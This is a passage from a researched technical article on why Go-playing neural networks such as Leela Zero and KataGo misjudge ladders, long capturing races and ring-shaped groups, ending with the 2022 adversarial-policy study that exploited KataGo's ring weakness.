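
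The 79.9% figure also applies only to ladders that run from upper right to lower left, one of four possible directions. The network performs about equally well in all four, but it has separate mechanisms for them. According to Du, work by Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman suggests that each of the other directions has its own breaker channel, similarly early in the network. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every point of the board, so it can recognize a pattern in different places, but it has to learn each rotation separately.

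The study's most important limitation may be one given in a footnote: Du used only two starting lengths for the ladders, because the network's judgement was much worse for shorter and longer ones. Du attributed the trouble with longer ladders to their rarity in training, since players almost never play a ladder out. Du gives no error rates for the other lengths, so it's unclear how quickly the judgement worsens. But the finding fits the self-play explanation and counts against the idea that the network has learned a general procedure, because an exact procedure for following the diagonal would not depend on how many steps the players had already completed.

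Leela Zero's fault is therefore best described as incomplete generalisation. By the end of its training, the network had learned more than a collection of individual positions, because it could detect breakers at different points for ladders in different places. However, it learned the four directions separately and did not reliably extend the skill to other lengths. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a comparable limit in a network that plays this box-pushing puzzle. That network solves zig-zag levels of one pattern up to 15 by 15 squares and fails on all larger ones.

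### Ladders from real games

Du's boards were deliberately simple, and ladders in real games are more complicated. They can pass close to several stones of both colours, or change direction when they meet one. A ladder breaker may work only if the chased side finds a further tactic. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021), a thread on Life in 19x19, discusses a position of this kind. One commenter attributed KataGo's mistake to a deep tactic involving the ladder breaker and called it a misreading, "not exactly a blind spot".

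In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested networks on a large collection of ladders from human games. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong amateurs on the Tygem server. One was purely convolutional, while the other had three transformer blocks among its ten, which let each point of the board draw directly on every other point. They then used a method called probing, in which they froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict from its internal activations whether the chased group would escape.

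On 166,500 test ladders, the probe was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% of the time for the mixed one. Half the ladders were escapes and half were captures, so always guessing the same outcome would be right about half the time. But the researchers counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so the convolutional network's score may understate how much information it contained. Ten blocks are enough to reach across the whole board, so distance alone can't explain the low score.

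These percentages don't carry over to Leela Zero, which had four times as many blocks and learned from self-play. Unlike patching, probing can show only that the network contains information about the ladder, not that it uses this information to choose a move. Du's channels that seemed to play out the ladder are an example of how much the presence of information can differ from its use.

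## What did KataGo's hand-coded ladder features fix?

KataGo's network does not have to learn whether a plain ladder works, because ordinary code supplies the answer as an input. As far as Wu could tell, this ended mistakes in common ladders, although Wu's training runs do not measure how much playing strength the ladder inputs alone add. The remaining errors tend to occur when the result depends on a move that the code does not consider.

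### The inputs

A Go network receives the board as a stack of planes, each a grid with one number for every point. Some planes show where the stones are. The 2016 AlphaGo also received two planes of ladder results, one for moves that capture a group in a ladder and one for moves that escape. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had trouble with ladders because they, like AlphaGo Zero, did without these planes. Their developers left them out partly to confirm DeepMind's result, according to a contributor to *Deep learning and ladder blindness*. In *Leela Zero progress thread*, one player suggested renaming the project Leela One and teaching it ladders.

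KataGo also starts from random play and learns only from its own games, but Wu restored some Go-specific inputs. Seven of the 18 planes in the 2020 version describe ladders and liberties:

| Number of planes | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder: now, one turn ago and two turns ago |
| 1 | Moves that catch an opposing group in a ladder |
| 3 | Stones in groups with exactly one, two or three liberties |

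In the example ladder, before White's first move, the plane for the current turn marks the Black stone at D4, and the plane for capturing moves marks E4. Both marks disappear if Black also has a stone on any of the six points from N16 to S16, but they stay if the extra stone is on M16 or T16. The input therefore differs between stones inside the six-point band and stones just outside it, the distinction Uberdude wanted to test in Leela Zero.

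The planes for earlier turns let the network detect changes. If D4 had a mark one turn ago and has none now, the last move saved the stone there.

Wu found that liberty counts alone made no significant difference to how networks handled ladders, because the groups involved are small and networks can already count their liberties.

### The solver

*model.py*, part of the code Wu used to try out ideas before KataGo, fills the same seven planes. It calls a small search to fill the ladder planes. In the pseudocode below, the defender owns the chased group and the attacker is trying to capture it.

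```
mark_ladders(board):
    for each group with 1 liberty:
        if captured(group, defender to move): mark the group
    for each group with 2 liberties:
        for each of the 2 liberties:
            attacker plays there
            if captured(group, defender to move):
                mark the group and record the move
            take the move back

captured(group, defender to move):
    if the group has 2 or more liberties: return NO
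    if the attacker has just taken a ko: return NO
    for each capture of an adjacent enemy group in atari,
    and for an extension at the last liberty:
        defender plays the move
        if not captured(group, attacker to move): return NO
    return YES

captured(group, attacker to move):
    if the group has 1 liberty: return YES
    if the group has 3 or more liberties: return NO
    for each of the 2 liberties:
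        attacker plays there
        if captured(group, defender to move): return YES
    return NO
```

Each call also undoes its trial moves before it returns. A mark on a group with two liberties means the ladder works if the opponent moves first.

The search needs no judgement because it tries every move these rules allow and stops only when the number of liberties decides the outcome. It also skips attacking moves that would obviously let the group reach three liberties. In the example, that leaves almost no side branches, so the solver finishes after roughly 60 moves without using the network. The ladder's length makes little difference to the solver, though it mattered a great deal to Leela Zero's network.

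The solver assumes that any ko resolves in the defender's favor, except in one kind of double ko, so it does not report captures that depend on winning a ko.

Whenever the code prepares a position for the network, it runs the ladder solver on the current board and the two before it. The network needs its input planes to evaluate a position, so the solver has to run on positions throughout the search tree, not only on the position in the game.

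### One ladder in hundreds of variations

Running the solver everywhere is useful because the same ladder can come up in hundreds of variations. A person reads it once, and again only if a move might have changed the result. Wu pointed out that without ladder inputs, a program can solve the ladder in one variation and then misjudge it in the next, so the search has to start again each time.

*Deep learning and ladder blindness* describes how Leela Zero's network can rate every ladder as promising, so the search has to reject the ones that fail. This works for ladders at or near the current position, but deeper in the tree the search often has too few visits left to check them. KataGo's solver provides the correct result for a plain ladder even in a position that receives only one visit.

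KataGo later gained a more general way to reuse what the search finds. KataGo's documentation describes a method from late 2020, subtree value bias correction, that adjusts the network's estimate for a position $n$:

$$U'(n) = U(n) - \lambda\,b$$

$U(n)$ is the network's estimate, and $b$ is its average overestimate of similar positions in the same tree, as measured by deeper search. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of that error to subtract. Two positions count as similar if they match in who moved last, where the last two moves were played, any point forbidden by ko, and the stones in the 5-by-5 area around the last move, including which are in atari. If the search in one variation shows that a local fight goes badly, the correction also lowers the estimate for that fight in other variations.

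This method is a poor substitute for the solver in ladders. A ladder breaker twelve points away lies outside the 5-by-5 area, so the method can group positions where the ladder works with positions where it fails. The solver instead recomputes the whole path each time.

### What the training runs measured

Wu tested the Go-specific features by training a version of KataGo without them. After about two days, the full version was rated 1329 Elo and the reduced version 1168. With that 161-point gap, the stronger version should win about 72% of their games. The reduced version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wu removed six components in separate runs, and only two others had larger effects. Training without the ownership and score targets took about 1.65 times as long, and training without the layers that summarise the whole board took about 1.60 times as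 long.

The result does not show how much the ladder planes contributed, because none of the six runs removed them alone. The reduced version also lacked the liberty planes, two planes marking areas that are safe even if the owner never answers, and an input for whether komi plus board size is odd or even. Wu also switched off two small optimisations that shorten the end of the game by discouraging pointless moves.

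The runs were also short. Going by the schedule of KataGo's main run, the networks had at most 15 blocks by the end. In xela's test, Leela Zero networks of that size could barely judge ladders without search, so an exact answer may have been especially valuable to them. A much larger network might gain less from it.

Wu had come closer to isolating ladders in earlier experiments that compared three ways of helping a network with them. The networks learned to predict professional moves, without self-play.

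One was a block of layers that shifted each row of the board sideways, so that diagonals became columns, and then carried information along them. With this block, a network trained only to identify capturable groups solved ladders that extended well beyond the network's normal reach. But when Wu put the block into a network that predicted moves, that network still did not learn ladders.

Wu also trained the move-prediction network on a second task, identifying every group that the opponent could capture by repeated atari. The network learned to identify short captures, such as those at the edge of the board, but not long ladders. Giving the second task more weight improved ladder detection but made the move predictions worse.

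Supplying the answer as an input worked best. The network then handled most ladders well, and its policy changed clearly depending on whether the ladder worked. Yet its average error in predicting moves hardly improved. The second task reduced the training loss, which was around 1.5 for these networks, by less than 0.01, and the ladder input reduced it only slightly further. Most positions contain no ladder that matters, so an average over all positions gives little weight to ladder mistakes, even though one can lose a game.

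Even with the input, the network sometimes tried to run from a ladder that the plane marked as working. Wu suspected that professionals make this mistake too rarely for their games to teach the network to avoid it. Wu expected self-play training to fix this quickly, since a program that runs from working ladders loses games and learns from the losses. Wu's later impression that common ladders no longer caused mistakes fits that prediction, but it is a developer's observation, not a measured error rate.

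### What the solver misses

The user who started *KataGo Ladder Blindness* found a remaining error around June 2021, while playing one of KataGo's networks against Leela Zero, and waited about six months to see whether further training would correct it. In December, KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 playouts.

KataGo chose the move a few moves before the ladder began, relying on a ladder that would not work. The developer blamed the error on a deep ladder-breaker tactic. The solver can't resolve that tactic in advance because it marks only groups that already have one or two liberties and considers only a few kinds of move. The planes contain nothing about the ladder until the search has played the moves leading up to it.

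The final network of KataGo's previous training run handled the same position correctly. The newer run continued from that network, so KataGo seems to have lost an ability it once had. Both networks presumably received the same ladder planes, so the difference would lie in what they had learned about the surrounding tactics.

Six months of training failed to help, which is not surprising. According to KataGo's documentation, training gives extra weight to positions where the search disagrees strongly with the policy network. A mistake that a search still makes after 500,000 playouts is unlikely to produce such a disagreement in self-play, where searches are far smaller. The developer offered to consider the position as a training example, which would avoid the problem for that position only.

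*Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude* includes another position, in which a human has to read five moves ahead to decide whether White has a ladder. A recent version of KataGo could not easily find the answer, but Leela Zero's network 258, which had no ladder inputs, could. KataGo's exact information about plain ladders evidently gave it no advantage here, though one position can't establish which program was better at ladders.

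The pseudocode's rules also exclude loose ladders, in which the attacker does not give atari on every move. The chased group may briefly have three liberties, but the attacker keeps reducing them until the group is captured. The solver returns "not captured" as soon as the group has three liberties on the attacker's turn or two on the defender's. It therefore leaves the group unmarked, and the network has to recognise the capture without this feature.

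Ladder breakers played with tempo, meaning with a threat that the opponent needs to answer, cause the opposite error. Suppose White has just put D4 in atari, and Black plays Q16, threatening to capture a large White group. If White answers the threat, Black can run with the ladder breaker already in place. Before Black plays Q16, the solver marks D4 as captured, because it lets the defender only extend or capture an adjacent group. The mark disappears once Q16 is on the board, so the planes become correct only after the key move and do not help the search find it. White could also ignore the threat and capture D4, and deciding which is worth more requires judgement that the solver does not have.

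The ladder inputs can discourage a good move. Occasionally a player should chase a group through a broken ladder because the forcing moves help to kill another group on the far side of the board. Wu gave a famous game of Lee Sedol's as an example. Wu found that a program with ladder inputs played such positions worse because it searched less deeply into ladders already marked as broken. A program without these inputs was more likely to play out the ladder in its search and find the effect on the other group. Wu accepted this weakness, estimating that ordinary ladders were at least 100 times as common.

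### Exact code or learned judgement?

Players disagreed about such features before KataGo appeared. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn argued that a program could apply the rule of six with little computation whenever there was an atari. It might get complicated cases wrong, but would do no worse in them than existing programs. Another contributor, Tryss, replied that the program would have to do this for every atari in the search, so it might not play better with the same thinking time. Bill Spight wondered why anyone should bother while programs were improving quickly without such additions.

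Wu's comparison does not settle the objection about time, because it leaves out the time the full version spent in the solver. Both versions had 1,600 visits per move, and Wu measured training by the amount of network computation.

Wu reports that KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal playouts, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal time. KataGo therefore kept its advantage despite any time its ladder solver took. This evidence is indirect and can't show how much the solver slowed KataGo, because the two programs differed in many other ways.

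The solver is a strong practical choice for plain ladders because, unlike Leela Zero's learned judgement, it is exact at any length.

The case against the features is that they fix the network's handling of one tactic but leave the cause of the error in place. Self-play still produces few long forced sequences played to the end, and the network still has to judge most such sequences without an exact answer. Someone also had to notice the problem with ladders and find a rule that describes them before writing the solver, so the same approach can't help with a blind spot that nobody has discovered.

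KataGo's developers do not appear to have abandoned the features. KataGo's update log for 2025 and 2026 lists larger networks, a new optimiser and the switch to transformers, but no change to the input planes. sanderland's *vibego-b7c106nbt* describes a small network derived from one of KataGo's 2023-generation networks. It uses 14 planes from a set labelled "KataGo v7 spatial features", but the description does not list which ones. Neither source confirms that the newest transformers receive the ladder planes. Transformers can relate distant points directly, so they may need the solver less than the convolutional networks of 2020 did.

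The liberty planes mark groups with one, two or three liberties, but they don't distinguish a group with four from a group with twelve, a difference that long capturing races depend on.

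## Why are long capturing races misjudged?

In a capturing race, two adjacent groups must each capture the other to survive. The result depends on exactly how many moves each side needs. Convolutional networks only approximate this count, and they are least accurate for large groups, where the capture that would expose the error is also the most moves away.

### Counting the moves

In the simplest race, neither group has an eye and the two groups share no liberties. Suppose Black's group has five liberties, White's has four, and White moves first. White needs five moves to capture and would finish on move 9. Black needs four and finishes on move 8, so Black wins. If Black has one liberty fewer, White captures first, on move 7.

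In general, the player who moves first wins a capturing race if their group has at least as many liberties as the opponent's. If both groups have $n$ liberties, the first player captures on move $2n-1$, so a race of 12 against 12 ends on move 23. If the first player has only 11, the opponent captures on move 22.

To judge this race at the start, a network has to detect a difference of one liberty between two groups with about a dozen each. If it can't, the search has to look more than 20 moves ahead through a great many sequences, because the players can fill the liberties in almost any order. KataGo's liberty planes mark only groups with three or fewer liberties, so they don't mark either group until move 17.

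### Liberties that count for more or less than one

Shared liberties change the arithmetic because a player who fills one also takes a liberty from their own group. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, gives a formula by Martin Müller for races in which the players can fill every liberty directly. Call the player who moves first the attacker, and suppose that the attacker has no eye. Let $\Delta$ be the attacker's unshared liberties minus the defender's, and let $S$ be the number of shared liberties. Points inside an eye count as the owner's unshared liberties. The attacker wins if $\Delta \ge F$, where

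$$F=\begin{cases} S & \text{if } S=0 \text{ or the defender has an eye}\\ S-1 & \text{if } S>0 \text{ and the defender has no eye}\end{cases}$$

The table applies this to races with three shared liberties.

| Attacker's unshared liberties | Defender's unshared liberties | Defender has an eye? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | No | Attacker captures on move 13 |
| 5 | 4 | No | Neither side can capture |
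| 7 | 4 | Yes | Attacker captures on move 13 |
| 6 | 4 | Yes | Defender captures |

In the second race, play stops with two shared liberties left because whoever fills one puts both groups in atari, and the opponent then captures first. Both groups therefore stay on the board, a result called seki. In the fourth race, the defender can safely fill all the shared liberties because the eye still provides another liberty.

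An eye can also take more moves to fill than it has points. A five-point eye takes eight, because the defender can capture the stones inside it and force the attacker to start again.

Approach moves add to the count as well. In one of Nakamura's examples, White's group has three liberties, but if Black fills the outside one directly, Black's surrounding stones are in atari and White captures five of them. Black has to play a protective move first, so White effectively has four liberties.

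Sometimes the number of liberties isn't settled. In another of Nakamura's problems, White has seven liberties and all of Black's are in two undecided regions. In the first region, Black gets four liberties by playing there first and none if White does. In the second, Black gets six by playing first. If White plays there first, Black gets four by answering and none by playing elsewhere.

It is Black's turn, and Black wins by taking the region worth four. White plays in the other region and Black answers, which leaves Black with eight liberties against seven and White to move. If Black takes the region worth six, which looks more attractive, White takes the other region. Black is then to move with six liberties against seven, and loses.

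Nakamura also constructed two whole-board races and estimated that they might stump strong professionals. In one, the real fighting ends on move 11, but the capture comes on move 49. In the other, the players fight until move 27, when Black has 22 liberties and White has 21. If they then only fill liberties, Black captures on move 69.

A ko makes the count depend on the rest of the board. If a group's last liberty is inside a ko, the opponent may have to win the ko before capturing, and each side can gain time with threats elsewhere.

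Strong players therefore count what Wu calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group, including approach moves and recaptures. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent must connect some stones before filling the other. The group then has three fighting liberties. A group might also have four fighting liberties against one enemy group and six against another. If a ko is involved, the number may not be whole.

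### Why large groups are hard to count

A convolutional layer can easily recognise a single liberty, because only the adjacent stones matter. To count a whole group's liberties, the network has to gather information from every part of the group and carry the total to wherever it affects a decision. This information has to travel along connected stones, since a nearby stone of the same colour may belong to another group. A long, winding group can therefore need more layers than the straight-line distance across it would require.

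The network also has to avoid counting the same point twice. Three stones in an L shape have seven liberties, but adding up each stone's empty neighbours gives eight, because the point inside the angle touches two stones.

Passing totals along the group can also count the same liberties more than once. Three stones in a row in the middle of the board have eight liberties: three next to each end stone and two next to the middle one. Suppose each stone repeatedly adds its neighbours' totals to its own. After one step the middle stone's total is eight, which is correct. After the next it is 18, because the second step counts the middle stone's own liberties and those of its neighbours again.

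A network could avoid this by keeping a separate total for each direction, so that a count arriving from the left travels only to the right. This works on a straight chain but is harder with branches and solid clumps, and in a group that closes into a ring the count can keep circulating. Du traced how Leela Zero evaluates ladders but not how it counts liberties, so we don't know which method the network uses.

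Wu's experience fits this account. Networks that could count the small groups in ladders had trouble with large groups, especially ones with many branches. In move-prediction experiments before KataGo, Wu tried two ways of helping information travel further.

One method, chain pooling, finds the largest value anywhere in a connected group and gives it to every stone in the group. It can't add up liberties, but it can carry information from one end of the group to the rest. It helped the network find the right reply in large capturing races. The other method, dilated convolution, replaces some filters with ones that take input from points two or three spaces apart. When the opponent filled a distant liberty in a race, an ordinary five-block network failed to respond, but one with dilated convolutions responded correctly.

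Wu also tried giving the network the liberty counts. As far as Wu could tell, this eliminated blind spots caused by a shortage of liberties, though a network could still misjudge a group's status for other reasons. This is good evidence that counting was the main difficulty in those positions. It doesn't show that KataGo judges long races correctly, because KataGo's planes only go up to three liberties and count literal liberties instead of fighting liberties.

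### Rules of thumb in Leela Zero

Leela Zero receives no liberty counts as input, and its users found positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari, or that a particular move would put the group in atari. Atari is the simplest case of a shortage of liberties, and a beginner can check for it by looking for empty points next to the group.

Wu took these failures as evidence that the networks don't learn a correct general method for counting liberties. In Wu's view, they accumulate rules of thumb that almost always work, but some combinations of these rules are too rare for training to correct. Wu added that expert play depends on fighting liberties, which have no fully rigorous definition. Training a network to win does little to teach it an exact count of literal liberties if a rougher measure usually predicts the result better.

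A shortage of liberties can also lead a network to misjudge a small fight. A player in *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* described a game against the program PhoenixGo in which Leela Zero's network 203 estimated its winning chances at up to 90%. It had missed the danger of an atari that filled one of its own liberties and let Black make use of a dead stone. Increasing the search to 10,000 playouts did not help.

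Bill Spight suggested in the same thread that such programs have no special skill at local reading, so they may miss the urgency of a situation they haven't learned to handle through self-play. The example doesn't involve a long race, but it shows that even a fairly large search can fail to correct a liberty error when the refutation is short.

### A 300-year-old test

In 1713, Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a collection of 183 Go problems. Many players consider problem 120 the hardest ever composed. Black moves first in a whole-board position, and the task is to find the result with best play.

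Much of the problem turns on a race between a White group on the left and a large Black group in the upper right. There is also a rare formation called a hanezeki, with a tail of Black stones that grows during play. At a certain point, White can either capture the tail or continue the race. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Variations of Our Solution (Ib)* (2021) sets out how the situation changes with the number of liberties in the main race:

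| Liberties | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 6 | White captures the tail and also Black's large group |
| 7 | Black can't lose a single move in the race, and can play elsewhere only if White has just done so |
| 8 | In some lines, White can't afford to lose a move either |
| 9 | In some lines, White risks a damaging ko |
| 10 or more | Black's large group can survive, and White then loses by a very large margin |

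*Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World* (Wu, 2019), a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes an attempt to train KataGo on this problem. Earlier programs, including the ordinary KataGo, had missed many of the key moves. Wu attributed these misses to the unusual shapes and to races so closely balanced that general knowledge helped little.

Wu trained KataGo's strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games, included so that the network would not get worse at them. About one in six of the games from the problem began at its initial position. The others began at positions from human analysis or from lines that KataGo had preferred earlier in the training. Wu gave the network no information about which moves or results people believed to be correct.

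Wu also set each game's komi to the value that KataGo currently estimated would make the game even, with a little random variation, so a mistake worth one or two points could decide the result. Without this adjustment, a player far ahead could have made such mistakes and still won, and the value network would have learned little from them.

The training addressed the two weaknesses of ordinary self-play by making the rare positions common and making small errors affect the result. It did not give the network a new way to count, but according to Jane Street, KataGo's evaluations became sensitive to single-liberty differences in the major fights. A convolutional network can therefore make such distinctions if it trains heavily on the relevant positions.

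### What KataGo found

KataGo learned the parts of the problem in an order that a person might not expect. Wu described the training in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019), a discussion that Thomas Redecker started under the name Cassandra. The program quickly stopped making some basic mistakes, such as losing a move in the race. It took much longer to learn how Black should reduce White's group on the left to one eye. The guzumi, a strange-looking but important move, became a strong suggestion only in about the last two days of training.

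For a while during training, KataGo overestimated how good a ko fight was for Black, so when it played White it began to avoid the hanezeki, often losing by 5 to 10 points. Later it found the moves that refuted the ko. If all the games had started from the initial position, this avoidance might have kept KataGo from reaching the positions it needed to correct the error. Wu left open whether training from the initial position alone would have worked.

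The best human solution had Black winning by three points. KataGo found new moves in the main line that pointed to a White win by two points, or at least by one. One of its first discoveries was an atari for White that works only on move 94. Redecker calculated that this move alone reduced Black's margin from three points to one if the race continued, and from five to one if White captured the tail.

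In some lines, KataGo's estimate was still far from the result of deeper analysis, and it could need tens of thousands of playouts to settle on the right move.

### What has changed since 2019

*KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* reports a later, longer attempt, in which Friday9i trained another KataGo network on the problem for 11 months, mostly on two graphics cards. Redecker looked for weaknesses in each version and supplied positions that exposed them, and Friday9i added these to the self-play training.

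In 2021, Redecker checked a line that was rare in the network's training and found errors in about half of a series of its self-play games. More playouts did not reliably reduce the mistakes. After Friday9i added these games to the training, the network played the line much better, but still not perfectly.

Redecker's website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 announced in February 2022 that the problem had "potentially been solved". In the 205-move main line, White wins by one point, or by two if White captured a stone before the problem begins. KataGo found this line in less than four months, and seven more months of training did not change it, even though the team encouraged the program to explore alternatives.

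Analysis in 2026 has left the result unchanged but found more ways to reach it. *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026), on Igo Hatsuyôron 120, reports that Redecker's and Friday9i's networks both favour the main race and give the same final score. This agreement is useful evidence, but the networks are not fully independent, because Redecker used games between them to find and correct mistakes in one.

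Those games also produced lines that avoid the main race and reach the same score. In one, White captures some Black stones on the left early, and Redecker considers this a viable solution. In another, Redecker's network was still losing 10 to 15 more games than it won against Friday9i's, so its evaluation of that line is less reliable.

The networks also evaluate some moves within the main race differently. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *News From the Main Semeai World* (2026) describes a new White move that Redecker's network rates highly but Friday9i's rates as clearly good for Black, probably because Friday9i's network has been trained on it less. For another new move, Redecker's network gives White more than twice the chance of success that Friday9i's does. The score has been stable since 2022, but it is based on heavy training and search and has not been proved.

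### What exact solvers can settle

An exact solver can prove the outcome of smaller fights. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that prove whether a group can live. When such a solver finds a way to live, it also works out which part of the board the proof depends on. It can then ignore the opponent's moves elsewhere and reuse the proof in any position with the same stones in that area.

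The researchers tested 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun. With a five-minute limit, an older method solved 11 of them, a solver that used these areas solved 68, and a version that also stored and reused the local patterns solved 83. The researchers examined seven problems closely and found two valid first moves that the book did not accept. One keeps the group alive with less territory, which the book treats as a failure, and the other is a new way to live.

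The solver chooses which moves to examine first using a small neural network, which made serious mistakes. In one problem that Black wins, it gave White a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another that White wins, it gave Black 0.99, which the search eventually corrected to −0.95. Both problems involve sacrificing several stones and then capturing some of the stones that took them. Shih and colleagues suggested that such patterns were too rare in the training data.

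These errors support the view that networks misjudge rare shapes, but they are weak evidence about KataGo's error rate, because the solver's network has only five blocks and the researchers did not test KataGo on the problems. Husna and Müller did compare KataGo with an exact solver, but on endgames, not large capturing races.

Long races would also be difficult for the life-and-death solver. The proof would have to cover both groups and all their liberties, which could span much of the board. The solver counts a group as alive only if the opponent couldn't capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. A group in seki fails this test even though neither player can profitably attack it, so a race that ends in seki would need a different standard.

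### How often do long races matter?

None of these experiments measured how often long races decide ordinary games. The best indirect evidence comes from Wu's early networks. Chain pooling improved their play in large races, but the network with one chain-pooling block won only 292 of 600 games against the version without it. Wu suggested that such positions might be rare, or that the block might have made the network worse at other things. An overall improvement of more than about three percentage points in win rate would probably have shown up in 600 games.

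Dilated convolutions did slightly better. At 400 playouts, the network that used them was rated 21 and 25 points higher than two networks without them, differences Wu considered within the normal variation between training runs. These networks were much weaker than today's, and neither change affected only capturing races. Still, the results suggest that better handling of long races adds little to average strength.

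Such races come up in ordinary games. Wu wrote in 2019 that large-scale fights were a known weakness of otherwise superhuman programs and that humans could sometimes handle them better. An average over ordinary games understates the danger from an opponent who knows about the weakness and tries to start such a fight.

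## Why do groups that form a ring fool the network, and does retraining cure it?

In 2022, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to start one kind of capturing race. The program gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a connected group whose stones form a closed ring around some enemy stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until shortly before its capture. Retraining has taught KataGo to beat each known version of the attack, but the researchers found a new version that worked against every retrained network they targeted.

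### How the trap works

The diagram shows a simplified example in the lower left corner of the board. Black (X) has a ring of 16 stones around seven White stones (O), and White surrounds the ring.

```
    A B C D E F G
8   . . O O . . .
7   O O . . O O O
6   O X X X X X O
5   O X O O . X O
4   O X O . O X O
3   O X O O O X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O O O O O
```

The ring has three liberties: C7, D7 and E5. The White stones inside have two, D4 and E5. If it is Black's turn, Black plays E5, White fills C7, and Black plays D4, capturing all seven White stones. The ring then has plenty of room for two eyes.

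If Black plays elsewhere first, White fills C7 and Black is one move too late. When Black then plays E5, White plays D7 and captures the ring. A beginner who counts the liberties can see that Black has to act immediately, but a player who thought the ring had six liberties would see no need to hurry.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical game in which KataGo, playing Black, fell into such a trap. KataGo estimated its chances at over 90% before move 10, because its opponent opened badly. At move 20, White started a small square group that looked dead in one quarter of the board. KataGo formed a ring around it, and from move 74 White gradually surrounded the ring. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and would then have won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had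 played for only a few months might have found the move.

In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until late, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

### A program trained against one opponent

Wang and colleagues call their program the adversary and KataGo the victim. The victim was KataGo's strongest network in mid-2022, and it did not learn during the experiment. The adversary could not read the victim's weights, but it could submit any position to the victim's network and see the output. Its training resembled KataGo's, with these changes:

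1. The adversary played against the victim instead of itself, and trained only on its own moves.
2. In its search, it used the victim's policy network to choose the victim's replies. It could therefore look for moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, even if they would fail against the best ones.
3. It started from random play against an early KataGo network without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later network or one with more visits.

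The team's first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary.

The researchers who trained the new adversary did not know about the weakness with rings, so they could not have steered it towards them. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning by attacking large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. Soon afterwards it switched almost entirely to rings. The ring weakness therefore seems closely related to KataGo's general difficulty with large groups, but easier to exploit.

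The finished adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training the victim. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives ten sample games at this setting against a version of the victim that cannot pass early. The adversary won eight of them by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board and depends on one enormous capture.

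The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month of public play on the KGS server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo's play.

People can exploit the same weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the strongest program available on KGS at the time, which ran a version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. According to *Human games*, another page on the team's website, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

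The adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it had never trained against either program, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Wu had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand in about 2020 or 2021, and reported in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that all of them misjudged rings in the same way. A few people therefore knew about the error before the discovery that an opponent could produce it in almost every game.

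### Counting round the ring

Wu suspects that the networks count some of a ring's liberties several times. They may count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, with a separate total for each direction. At each step, each total moves one stone further and adds that stone's liberties.

This works if the group has ends, even if it also has branches, because the totals stop growing when they have covered every stone. In a ring, they never reach an end. After $t$ steps, the count at each stone covers the stone itself and $t$ stones in each direction. For a ring of $n$ stones with $k$ liberties, each credited to one stone, the average count is

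$$L(t) = \frac{k\,(1+2t)}{n}$$

The ring in the diagram has $n=16$ and $k=3$. After eight steps the count is about 3, which is correct, but it rises to about 6 after 16 steps and about 9 after 24. A network with 40 blocks has about 80 convolutional layers, enough in principle for information to go round this ring five times. A real network is unlikely to follow the formula exactly, but any method of this type would overestimate the ring's safety.

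Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested that the network may count eyes in a similar way. If it counted one eye twice, it would evaluate the ring as having two eyes and being impossible to capture.

The correct method needs a record of which points the network has already counted. Wu compared leaving out this record to a common programming mistake, in which a program explores a graph without marking the points it has visited. The program still works if the graph has no loops, but may run forever if there is one.

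Ordinary self-play would do little to correct such a mistake. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, and the network can recognise them with only a few layers. But Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable example appears only every few years.

A network that overrates a ring is often right by luck. Players call an eye false if the stones around it connect only through the eye itself. Such an eye is normally worthless, because the opponent can attack one part of the group and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, the stones on either side of the eye also connect the long way round, so two such eyes can keep the whole group alive.

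### Opening and closing the ring

Wu tested the idea by editing positions and watching how KataGo's predictions changed. Because KataGo predicts who will own each point as well as who will win, Wu could see which groups it predicted would survive.

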